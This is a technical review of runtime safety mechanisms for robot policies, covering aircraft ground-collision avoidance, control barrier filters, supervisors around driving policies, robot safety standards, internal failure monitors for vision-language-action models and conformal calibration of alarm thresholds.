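Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit issued spoken warnings and the instructor called three times over the radio, but the student could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings were correct and came in time, but saving the pilot required a mechanism with the authority to act.

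Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

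The individual rescues are strong evidence that the system works. They don't give a failure rate, because the counts leave out crashes that happened despite the system and unnecessary recoveries.

Air forces are still extending its use. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a crash-avoidance system of this kind, Maariv reported on 2 December 2026 in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

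This record took nearly three decades of research, and the problem is in several ways easier than protecting a hand at the cup table.

| What the mechanism needs | F-16 near the ground | Robot arm near a person |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the hazard | A stored map of ground that stays still | A live estimate of a hand that can move at any time |
| The machine's own state | Precise navigation and known flight performance | Joint sensors, with some uncertainty about the object in the gripper |
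| A recovery that works | Roll upright and pull up | Usually braking, although a stopped arm can still trap a hand |
| Independence from camera faults | Yes, because the prediction uses no camera image | Only with another sensor for locating the hand |

### Safety filters and the control barrier condition

A Simplex decision module replaces the main controller completely. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command only if

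rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system may approach the edge quickly while h is large, but has to slow down as h shrinks. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the set never reaches the edge.

Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from the person's hand, and the hand is still. Then h is the distance minus 0.1 metres. If α is 2, then at a distance of 0.3 metres, h is 0.2 and the arm may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 metres, h is 0.05 and the limit falls to 0.1 m/s.

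The filter only has to change the part of the motion directed at the hand. Let v be the velocity that the policy commands and n the direction from the gripper to the hand, with length 1. The nearest permitted velocity is

v − max(0, n·v − α·h)·n.

If the policy commands 0.6 m/s straight at the hand from 0.3 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s. It leaves a sideways movement of the same speed unchanged. When the hand moves towards the arm, the filter subtracts the hand's speed from the limit. A hand approaching at 0.5 m/s leaves a limit of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s.

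The choice of α depends on the arm's braking delay and deceleration. With the values used earlier, an arm with 0.2 metres of room can stop in time from about 0.58 m/s, which is faster than the 0.4 m/s that the filter allows with α = 2. For these brakes, α = 2 is conservative as long as the room is less than 0.6 metres. A designer who ignored the delay might choose a much larger α, and the filter would then permit speeds from which the arm cannot stop in time.

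All of this depends on the measured distance being correct. Suppose glare makes the perception system place the hand 0.3 metres away when the true distance is 0.15 metres. The filter then permits an approach at 0.4 m/s, four times the safe speed. If the 15-centimetre error persists and the arm moves as fast as the filter allows, it enters the 10-centimetre margin after about 0.14 seconds and touches the hand after about 0.7 seconds. At contact, the filter's value of h is still positive, so the filter still classifies the state as safe.

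A designer who knows that the distance is never overestimated by more than ε can subtract ε from h. With ε at 0.15 metres, an estimate of 0.3 metres again gives a limit of 0.1 m/s, which is safe. However, the arm must now stay 25 centimetres from the estimated position of the hand even when the estimate is perfect, so it may be unable to pick up a cup beside the hand. A larger ε therefore makes the robot less useful, and filters that depend on learned perception have to obtain ε from a network that may itself be receiving unfamiliar images.

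Filters have weaknesses even with perfect perception, and Jäger and colleagues (2026) list several as reasons to prefer Simplex on small computers. Near the edge of the safe set, a filter can switch on and off rapidly, which makes the motion rough and wears out the motors. For some machines, the calculation has no dependable time limit, and motor limits can leave the filter with no permitted command. At the cup table, the filter could run out of permitted commands when the person reaches in from both sides at once.

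They also consider blending, which takes a weighted average of the main and fallback commands. This gives smoother motion, but conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the averaged command may steer the robot straight into it.

### Supervisors around driving policies

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex-style supervisor around LMDrive, a VLA policy that drives a simulated car. The fallback was a rule-based planner with access to the road map and the true positions of other road users. The supervisor would switch to the fallback if LMDrive's planned path conflicted with an instruction to turn before a junction, or if the car failed to move for about 1.5 seconds with the throttle open.

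In 96 logged runs, the supervisor never switched, but the software around it still affected the driving by limiting every steering command to 0.8 and every throttle command to 0.9 of the full range. The table gives driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. Each score comes from 16 routes with five repetitions. "Extra training" means training on ranked examples of good and bad driving, and "richer text" means prompts that describe nearby hazards and how they affect the next manoeuvre.

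| Policy | Alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| LMDrive with extra training | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| LMDrive with extra training and richer text | 40.5 | 35.7 |

The gains in the first two rows are small and their 95% intervals overlap, so the passive limits may have had no real benefit. With richer text, the same limits coincided with a drop of 4.7 points. The intervals barely overlap, so the harm is likely but not certain. Li and colleagues explain that the better-informed policy steered more sharply to avoid hazards, and that the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, since a fixed limit on commands applies regardless of why the policy issued them.

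Li and colleagues also tried a conventional monitor that braked whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. It cut the score of the policy with extra training from 32.5 to 22.0. Frequent false alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly, until the simulator counted it as blocked and the route timed out. The infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, also fell from 0.754 to 0.658.

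Testers have to introduce faults on purpose, because a supervisor that never switches provides no evidence that its switch would work. Even then, a supervisor can respond only to the kinds of danger its rules cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a forbidden zone. A Simplex supervisor that checked for collisions and road position detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission in 44% of the runs, the same as with no supervisor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission's rules would hold raised mission completion to 73%.

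At the cup table, a collision check would accept a smooth, slow movement that puts the wrong cup on the tray. That mistake could matter if the cup contains someone's medicine. A conventional supervisor cannot detect it from positions and speeds alone, but reading the intended target from the policy's representations might reveal it.

### Robot standards, European law and makers' safety functions

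Industrial robots already have safety functions that work separately from the program that moves them. The main international standard, ISO 10218 (current edition 2025), requires robots to have a protective stop, which safeguards such as light curtains can trigger automatically, and a separate emergency stop for people to press.

A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also uses a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An arm holding a full cup might spill less in a controlled stop, but it would take longer to lose power.

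ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of the control system behind a safety function. Robot safety functions commonly have to reach performance level d with a Category 3 structure. This means that they average less than one dangerous failure per million hours and that no single fault disables them. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for use near people, states that the safety functions of its e-Series meet this level, including limits on joint speed, force and stopping distance.

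These grades concern faults in the safety system itself. They don't measure how often a neural network fails to detect a hand, so a monitor running on highly reliable hardware could still miss many dangerous situations.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), incorporated into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, includes speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a minimum distance between a person and a robot. This distance is the sum of how far the person could move before the robot stops, the robot's stopping distance, and allowances for intrusion and for errors in measuring both positions. The arm in the earlier example takes 0.45 seconds to stop, including the delay. A person walking at the usual assumed speed of 1.6 m/s could cover 72 centimetres in that time. Adding the arm's 16 centimetres of travel gives 88 centimetres, before the allowances for intrusion and measurement errors.

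An arm could hardly work at that speed with someone on the other side of a metre-wide table. The main alternative is power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits for each part of the body. This protects a person even when perception fails completely, although a sharp or hot object in the gripper can still injure them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires that control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If a machine-learning component with such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in assessing it. It is open to interpretation whether "self-evolving" includes networks whose weights stay fixed after training, and the answer could determine how a developer must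 certify a representation-level monitor.

A developer can use such a monitor only to request a protective stop from the robot's existing safety system, so that people's basic protection doesn't depend on it. If the monitor misses a hand, the limits on force and speed still apply. The monitor should not be able to cancel a stop or raise those limits, because a fault in the learned component could then disable the protection meant to contain it.

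## Choosing which internal signal to monitor

A monitor inside the policy has to reduce thousands of activations to a number that rises when something is going wrong. Researchers have tried measuring how far the activations are from those in training, and estimating how closely they resemble past failures, how much of the task remains, or which objects in the image influence the next movement. Almost all tests of these monitors treat task failure as the event to detect, so an alarm before a harmful movement counts as a false alarm if the robot completes its task.

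### Distance from the training features

The simplest approach needs no examples of failure. The developer runs the training data through the policy and records a vector of activations, z, for each moment. From these vectors the developer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. During operation, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

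D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The inverse covariance divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. A deviation of 1 scores 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. At the cup table, the first activation might track the position of the gripper, which changes constantly, and the second might track the colour of the table, which hardly changed in training. A new tablecloth could score 100, while a gripper three standard deviations from its usual position would score only 9.

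Adding a constant λ to every variance reduces this effect. With λ = 0.1, the score of 100 falls to about 9, while the score of 1 falls only to 0.91. But this also lowers the scores of low-variance directions that matter, such as one that changes only when something covers the lens. Statistics from normal operation can't separate these directions from the harmless ones, because both kinds barely varied during training.

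The formula also treats the training data as a single cluster. A policy that has learned many tasks may produce several clusters, and activations in the empty space between them can get a low score.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) applies the distance to the last features before the action output, and tests it on π0.5 and on X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters. In both policies, these features depend on the image and on the random noise from which the action expert starts. The monitor therefore runs the expert's first step from the same noise sample every time, so that only changes in the input can change the score.

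The monitor also keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk and uses the largest distance over all positions. With X-VLA on a toy kitchen task, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, from 0.67 to 1.00. The distance formula mattered less. Two learned alternatives performed about as well on average, but one fell from 0.73 to 0.49 on π0.5 when given features computed from random noise.

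### Disagreement between action chunks

VLA-FAIL combines the distance with a check on the policy's output. When a robot executes only part of a chunk, the unused end of the old chunk and the beginning of the new one cover the same moments. The monitor averages

|old position − new position| / v

over the shared moments, where v is the range of the gripper's planned movement in that direction. A disagreement of 2 centimetres counts as 0.1 in a movement of 20 centimetres and as 0.5 in a movement of 4 centimetres, where it could make the gripper tip the cup over.

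Policies sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so the monitor smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. After a lasting jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven runs of the policy to pass half its new level. The check can't work on a policy that executes every action in each chunk, as Kim and colleagues' version of OpenVLA does.

The table shows results for π0.5 on a real arm, in per cent. Each task had 72 to 121 episodes, and in a third to a half of these episodes the objects had unfamiliar positions, colours or neighbours. Seligmann and colleagues set the thresholds from 20 successful episodes per task, aiming for 5% false alarms.

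| Task | Failures detected by feature distance | By chunk disagreement | By either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking small blocks | 3 | 82 | 82 | 14 |
| Putting cubes in a drawer | 61 | 50 | 69 | 33 |
| Toy kitchen | 1 | 89 | 89 | 12 |
| Stacking T-shaped objects | 53 | 35 | 66 | 0 |
| Putting a cup in a toy mixer | 24 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

The feature distance detected almost no failures on two tasks, partly because one odd episode among the 20 can raise the threshold above the scores of most failures. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because only about 12 to 67 successful episodes per task were left to measure them. For X-VLA, the combined monitor detected 52% to 100% of failures with up to 17% false alarms, but one of its results with no false alarms is based on about two successful episodes.

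Seligmann and colleagues measure delay by averaging the time of the first alarm over many thresholds, counting a missed failure as detected when the episode ends. As a share of the episode, the combined monitor's delay on π0.5 ranged from about 31% for the T-shaped objects to 65% for the drawer. Monitoring lengthened a run of π0.5 only slightly, from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

The two signals complement each other. Chunk disagreement works well when the arm becomes jerky. Feature distance usually detects failures earlier, and it can catch an arm that repeats the same failed grasp, which chunk disagreement may miss because successive plans can agree. Both signals can miss a policy that confidently stops or carries out the wrong instruction.

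### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

A distance score measures novelty rather than failure, though the two often occur together. The new tablecloth is novel, but the cup is as easy to grasp as before.

The same problem is larger when the task is new. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing scores 50%. On OpenVLA, a version of the Mahalanobis monitor that also used examples of failure scored 67.0% on tasks that had contributed to its statistics and 51.3% on other tasks, so even the extra information didn't transfer.

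It is more worrying when a policy fails on a familiar-looking image, because a novelty monitor raises no alarm. A wet cup may slip from the gripper even though the camera image looks like those from hundreds of successful grasps. The policy may also have learned the wrong habit. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave a fine-tuned π0.5 an instruction naming a different fruit from the one it normally picked up in that scene. The arm reached for the usual fruit in all ten episodes. The image had not changed, so a visual novelty monitor would have had nothing to detect.

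Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise, colour shifts, blur or an obstruction to the images partway through 3,600 simulated episodes, and compared these with 300 normal ones. On tasks included in its data, a Mahalanobis monitor separated altered moments from normal ones with an AUROC (the probability that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one) of 0.986. When they ranked whole episodes by their highest score, the AUROC dropped to 0.775. One odd moment is enough to give a normal episode a high maximum, so a score that works well frame by frame may still interrupt many good episodes.

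At the cup table, a novelty alarm is therefore a reason to slow down or check the camera. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the next movement is safe, especially if the policy has often made the same dangerous movement before.

### Probes trained on failed episodes

A developer who has recordings of failures can use them to train a probe that detects failures. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a small network on the policy's activations to predict whether the episode will fail. One version applies a feed-forward network to each timestep, and the other uses a recurrent network that also draws on information from earlier timesteps.

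The labels are crude, because SAFE gives every moment of a failed episode the label "failure". If the arm reaches for the cup perfectly and drops it eight seconds later, the good reach counts as failure too. Hide-and-Seek, the method of Park and colleagues, uses the same episode labels but lets the training find the bad moments. It gives each moment a score s between 0 and 1 and compares the peaks of a failed and a successful episode through the loss

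max(0, m − highest s in the failed episode + highest s in the successful one).

With a margin m of 1, a peak score of 0.7 in the failed episode and 0.2 in the successful one give a loss of 0.5. Training reduces the loss by raising the first peak and lowering the second, so the rest of the failed episode can still score low. In each failed episode, a second term pushes the average score after the steepest rise above the average before it.

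Park and colleagues recorded 500 simulated episodes for each policy, including 210 for training and 255 for testing. They ran OpenVLA and π0 on the long tasks in LIBERO, and π0.5 on VLABench, another set of simulated tasks. They also ran π0.5 on a real arm, with 160 episodes in each of two task groups. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Policy and setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
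|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 82.3 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 87.0 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 78.8 | 64.1 | 85.6 | 71.3 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 99.2 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 78.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

The SAFE columns show its feed-forward version, which was usually stronger. Each real-arm result comes from a test set of only 36 or 40 episodes, so a difference of a few points means little.

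Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how errors divide between misses and false alarms. A score of 85% could mean 90% detection with 20% false alarms, or 80% detection with 10%. Park and colleagues averaged their simulated results over thresholds chosen to target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. At a 20% rate, a robot would stop needlessly in one out of five good episodes, which would soon annoy its users, and they might switch the monitor off.

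Hide-and-Seek's timing is more encouraging. On LIBERO, its alarms came on average 2% to 8% of the episode's length before the failure visibly began. On OpenVLA's new tasks, feed-forward SAFE's alarms came on average 27% of the episode's length after that point. These averages cover only the failures each monitor detected. GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure from video, and four people who checked 76 of the recordings agreed with 91% of its marks.

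Both methods use features closely tied to the robot's action. Park and colleagues average the activations of the action tokens over all layers for OpenVLA, and take the last hidden state of the action expert for π0 and π0.5. These features combine information about the scene and the intended movement, which helps explain why they predict failure better than novelty scores do.

A supervised probe could also learn to detect physical harm if a developer labelled episodes by contact force or collisions instead of task success. The published probes didn't do this. Collecting enough harmful episodes near a real person would be unacceptable, so the episodes would have to come from simulation or from tests with a dummy hand.

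### Progress through the task

A robot that has got stuck makes no progress, and a progress probe can detect this without examples of failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe on the language backbone of π0.5 to estimate the remaining share of a task. For moment t in a successful demonstration of length T, the correct answer is 1 − t/T. If successful episodes take μ seconds on average, the monitor's score during operation is

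estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose moving the cup normally takes ten seconds. After six seconds, 40% of the task should remain. If the gripper is still searching for the cup and the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold δ.

The formula also makes this signal slow to detect a stuck arm. If the arm was on schedule when it got stuck, the estimate stays constant while the expected value falls by 1/μ every second, so the alarm comes δ·μ seconds later. With δ at 0.3, that is three seconds, however obvious the fault. The delay is longer if the arm was ahead of schedule.

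Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe to 300 successful simulated demonstrations and tested it on 600 episodes, half of them failures, from six VLABench tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected none of the failures in the first quarter of the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On average, the alarm came 60% of the way through the episode. AUROC for whole episodes was 0.909 and dropped only to 0.900 on tasks the probe had not seen, so the signal transfers well between tasks.

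The researchers also tested the probe on a Franka arm, with 20 episodes for each of six tasks. AUROC for single moments ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 on five tasks, but was 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than chance. Spilled beans occupy a small part of the image and don't stop the arm from finishing its movement. When the researchers left the pouring task out of the probe's training data, AUROC on that task was 0.84. It is odd that removing relevant training data helped so much, and 20 episodes may be too few for a stable result.

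Monitoring progress reveals little about how the robot achieves it. An arm can hit the person's wrist and still get a normal score if it delivers the cup on schedule. The monitor may also raise an alarm when the arm falls behind schedule because it is waiting for the person to withdraw a hand.

### Attention to the named objects

If someone asks for the blue cup and the image of a white cup has more influence on the movement, something may be wrong before the gripper reaches either of them. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a monitor on this idea. It measures the attention that each image patch receives and weights it by its effect on the predicted action, which it obtains from gradients. Object masks then show which patches belong to which object. The share of attention on object o is

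sₒ = Σ aₚ·cₚₒ,

where the sum runs over all patches, aₚ is the weighted attention on patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of the patch that the object covers.

The monitor groups these shares into four values, one each for the objects in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. It compares the sequence of values with one from a successful episode. Dynamic time warping aligns the two sequences by stretching or compressing parts of them, so a slow reach can still match a fast one. The monitor raises an alarm if the sequence departs from the successful pattern, or if the full pattern fails to appear, for three continuous seconds.

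Darwish and colleagues tested four policies on ten LIBERO tasks, each with 13 rewordings of the instruction, for 130 episodes per policy. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped by mistake | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
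| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

These are the best detection rates at about 5% false alarms among the monitors in this section, but the test favours this signal. The test changed only the wording of the instruction, not the objects, their positions or the starting camera image. A reworded instruction often makes the policy pursue the wrong object, which is what the monitor measures. The results are little evidence of how well the monitor would detect failures caused by glare or a moved camera. Darwish and colleagues also reconstructed the stops from recordings, so they did not test whether the monitor could halt a moving arm.

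In most of the failures the monitor did not detect, the attention was on the correct object but the gripper missed it. Glare that shifts the cup's apparent position by a few centimetres could cause the same kind of failure.

The monitor is also slow by design. It skips the first two seconds and then requires three seconds of abnormal attention, so it can't stop an episode before 5.0 seconds, which is also the median for π0.5. At half a metre per second, an arm travels 2.5 metres in that time, more than enough to cross the table. The signal is therefore better for detecting a wrong goal than for preventing an imminent collision.

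Most tests used perfect object masks from the simulator. When a segmentation network supplied the masks, detection fell by at most five percentage points, although the gripper's mask still came from the simulator. The monitor also needs a successful recording of a similar task. In a separate test, OpenVLA completed none of 24 feasible new instructions, so a developer would have had no successful recording of those instructions to use for comparison.

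Darwish and colleagues ran a SAFE-style probe on the same episodes with the same alarm rule. The probe detected between 73% and 100% of failures, depending on the policy. Attention's lowest detection rate across the policies was higher than the probe's, but the probe did better on OpenVLA-OFT, where it detected every failure.

### Internal monitors and external models

An external monitor interprets the camera images with a separate model. A large vision-language model can describe a failure in words and may recognise one that was not in the training data, but it takes much longer to run.

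Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their progress probe with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from robot video. The table shows results from the 600 simulated episodes, with detection measured at a false alarm rate of 5%. The times exclude the policy's own computation, which the internal monitors reuse.

| Monitor | AUROC, whole episodes | Failures detected by halfway | By the end | Time per check |
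|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0.930 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.923 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, unchanged | 0.779 | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

After fine-tuning on successes and failures from the same tasks, the external model matched recurrent SAFE, but each check took 550 milliseconds, about 3,000 times as long. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers 27 centimetres in that time. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, on episodes of OpenVLA. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, while Hide-and-Seek took one millisecond and reached 84.3%. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the data, because Hide-and-Seek was trained on failures and Qwen3-VL was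 used without such training.

External monitors can also be much smaller. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise failure from the features of a separate, frozen DINOv2 encoder. A second network predicts the features that would follow from the proposed action chunk and estimates the risk before the arm moves. On OpenVLA, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 68.7% for feed-forward SAFE, and its alarm came on average after 33% of the episode, compared with 64% for SAFE. On π0, their balanced accuracies were nearly equal, at 86.5% for ReAP and 86.9% for SAFE.

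SAFE's result for OpenVLA is well below the 77.5% to 82.3% that Park and colleagues measured for the same policy and set of tasks. The episodes, training and thresholds differed, and each group was testing a rival to its own method. A developer should therefore compare the candidate signals again on the robot that will use them.

An external encoder still works if fine-tuning has damaged the policy's own features, but if the two share a camera, a camera fault can disrupt both. A large vision-language model might be useful for slower checks, such as whether the right cup is on the tray, while a fast internal monitor tracks the movement.

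### Reading the vision encoder itself

VLA-FAIL, SAFE, Hide-and-Seek, the progress probes and OGAM all raise their alarms from information that arises after the vision encoder.

| Monitor | Where it reads | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | Last features before the action output, plus the action chunks | The fine-tuning data and some successful episodes |
| SAFE, Hide-and-Seek | Features of the action tokens or the action expert | Successful and failed episodes |
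| Progress probes | Language backbone | Successful demonstrations and their usual duration |
| OGAM | Attention on image patches, weighted by its effect on the action | A successful recording of each task, and object masks |
| ReAP | A separate vision encoder | Successful and failed episodes |

The closest evidence about the policy's own encoder comes from the progress probes. In their earlier study, Bhardwaj and colleagues could read progress from the early layers of π0.5's SigLIP encoder, but they built the alarm on the first layer of the language backbone. The alarm reached an AUROC of 0.960 for whole episodes on kinds of image damage that were not in its training data. Feed-forward SAFE, trained on other kinds of damage, reached 0.894. This suggests that features near the encoder can support a useful alarm for visual faults, at least in simulation.

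Image features from a separate encoder worked less well. In the later study, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a novelty monitor that used DINO features. Its AUROC for whole episodes fell from 0.881 on familiar tasks to 0.667 on new ones. On the real arm, where it scored single moments, its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 over the six tasks, close to chance. Many of the arm's failures came from contact and spilling, which may hardly change the image until it is too late.

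An encoder-level monitor could warn earlier, mainly if the encoder also runs between policy runs. Running it on every camera frame, at 30 frames a second, would reduce the longest wait for new features from half a second to about 0.03 seconds. In the earlier braking example, this would cut the stopping distance from 41 centimetres to about 18, provided the monitor recognised the danger in the first frame that showed it. The gain within a single policy run is small, because all of π0.5 takes less than a tenth of a second on a fast graphics card.

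Such a monitor can also link the alarm to a cause. Most visual tokens still correspond to a place in the image, so a separate distance for each one could show that the problem lies in the patches around the blue cup. Averaging the tokens, as the progress probes do, would lose this information and dilute a local fault. Suppose a feature normally varies by one standard deviation, independently in each of 256 patches, and glare shifts it by ten in two of them. The average moves by 20/256, or 0.08, while its normal standard deviation is 1/16, or 0.06, so the shift in the average is only 1.25 standard deviations.

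An encoder that processes the image without the instruction has no information about the task, so its signal can't distinguish glare on the cup that the robot needs from glare on an empty corner of the table. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same limitation one step later in the network, where a probe on the first backbone layer gave almost the same progress estimate when they changed the object named in the instruction. A probe at layer 10, which they trained to respond to the instruction, did react to the change, but it tracked progress much less accurately.

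Training on actions also makes the features more useful for predicting failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was trained from, and got an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5.

For the cup table, it would be sensible to use an encoder-level score to detect and locate camera faults, and a signal from later in the policy to judge whether they affect the task. Glare on the empty corner would then raise only the encoder-level score, and the robot could continue at reduced speed.

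## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the arm at the cup table keeps stopping for no reason, and if it is too high, the arm carries on through real failures. Many developers of VLA monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false-alarm rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The limit holds only while the robot works under the conditions in which the developer collected the data, so it is not guaranteed when those conditions change in the ways the monitor is supposed to catch.

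### The conformal procedure

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a common version of the procedure. Their policies are smaller than a VLA policy, but the steps are the same:

1. Run the policy until it has completed n successful episodes that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Take the highest score from each episode.
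3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th value, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With α at 0.05 and 19 episodes, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest value. If the next successful episode comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so it ranks first and causes a false alarm one time in 20. With 99 episodes, k is 95, and a new episode causes a false alarm if it ranks among the top five of 100. With 10 episodes, k is 11, but there are only 10 values, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

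The lowest false-alarm rate that n episodes can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), which is 9.1% for 10 episodes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an ordinary quantile, which omits the "+ 1", so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. The omission matters when data are scarce. With 20 episodes, the ordinary 95% quantile can be the 19th-lowest value, which a new episode exceeds with a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, rather than the intended 5%.

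The limit applies to whole episodes because the procedure uses each episode's highest score. If a developer instead set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, an average of 19 steps in a 380-step episode would exceed it, and most good episodes could contain an alarm. Adding monitors also raises the false alarm rate. Two monitors with a limit of 5% each can together raise a false alarm in up to 10% of good episodes.

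The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A particular set, especially a small one, can give a worse threshold. The last column of the table assumes that the episodes are independent.

| Successful episodes | Threshold for α = 0.05 | Lowest rate it can guarantee | Chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 9.1% | – |
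| 19 | Highest value | 5% | 14% |
| 99 | 95th value | 1% | 3% |

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated their monitor on only seven episodes of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. They aimed to raise no alarm in 85% of good episodes. Over 32 random splits of the data, the monitor averaged 87.9%, but the result varied by about 17 percentage points either way.

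### Missed failures and false alarms together

The procedure uses no failed episodes, so it sets no limit on missed failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated several monitors on 19 episodes per surgical task, all with α at 0.05, and tested them on 320 failed episodes. False-alarm rates stayed between 0% and 7.5%, but the monitors detected anywhere from 1.6% to 95.6% of the failures. One monitor, which scored how unfamiliar each image looked, missed all ten failures in which the camera froze, probably because every frozen image looked normal.

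A developer who has recordings of failures can limit both false alarms and missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a probe on the backbone of GR00T. Its method, Learn-then-Test, looks for thresholds that meet two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected by the time they begin. It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. When that happens, the developer knows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

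In the runs that returned a threshold, both targets held on every set of new episodes from familiar tasks. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of the runs. This is consistent with the theory, which limits the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. With 19 calibration episodes, the true false-alarm rate is at or below 5% for about 62% of possible calibration sets.

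Even a valid threshold can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f),

where π is the share of episodes that fail, d is the share of failures detected and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose d is 80% and f is 5%. If the robot fails in 5% of episodes, 46% of its alarms are real. If it fails in 1%, only 14% are. Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on its break-even false-alarm rate, at which needless stops cost as much as the failures they prevent.

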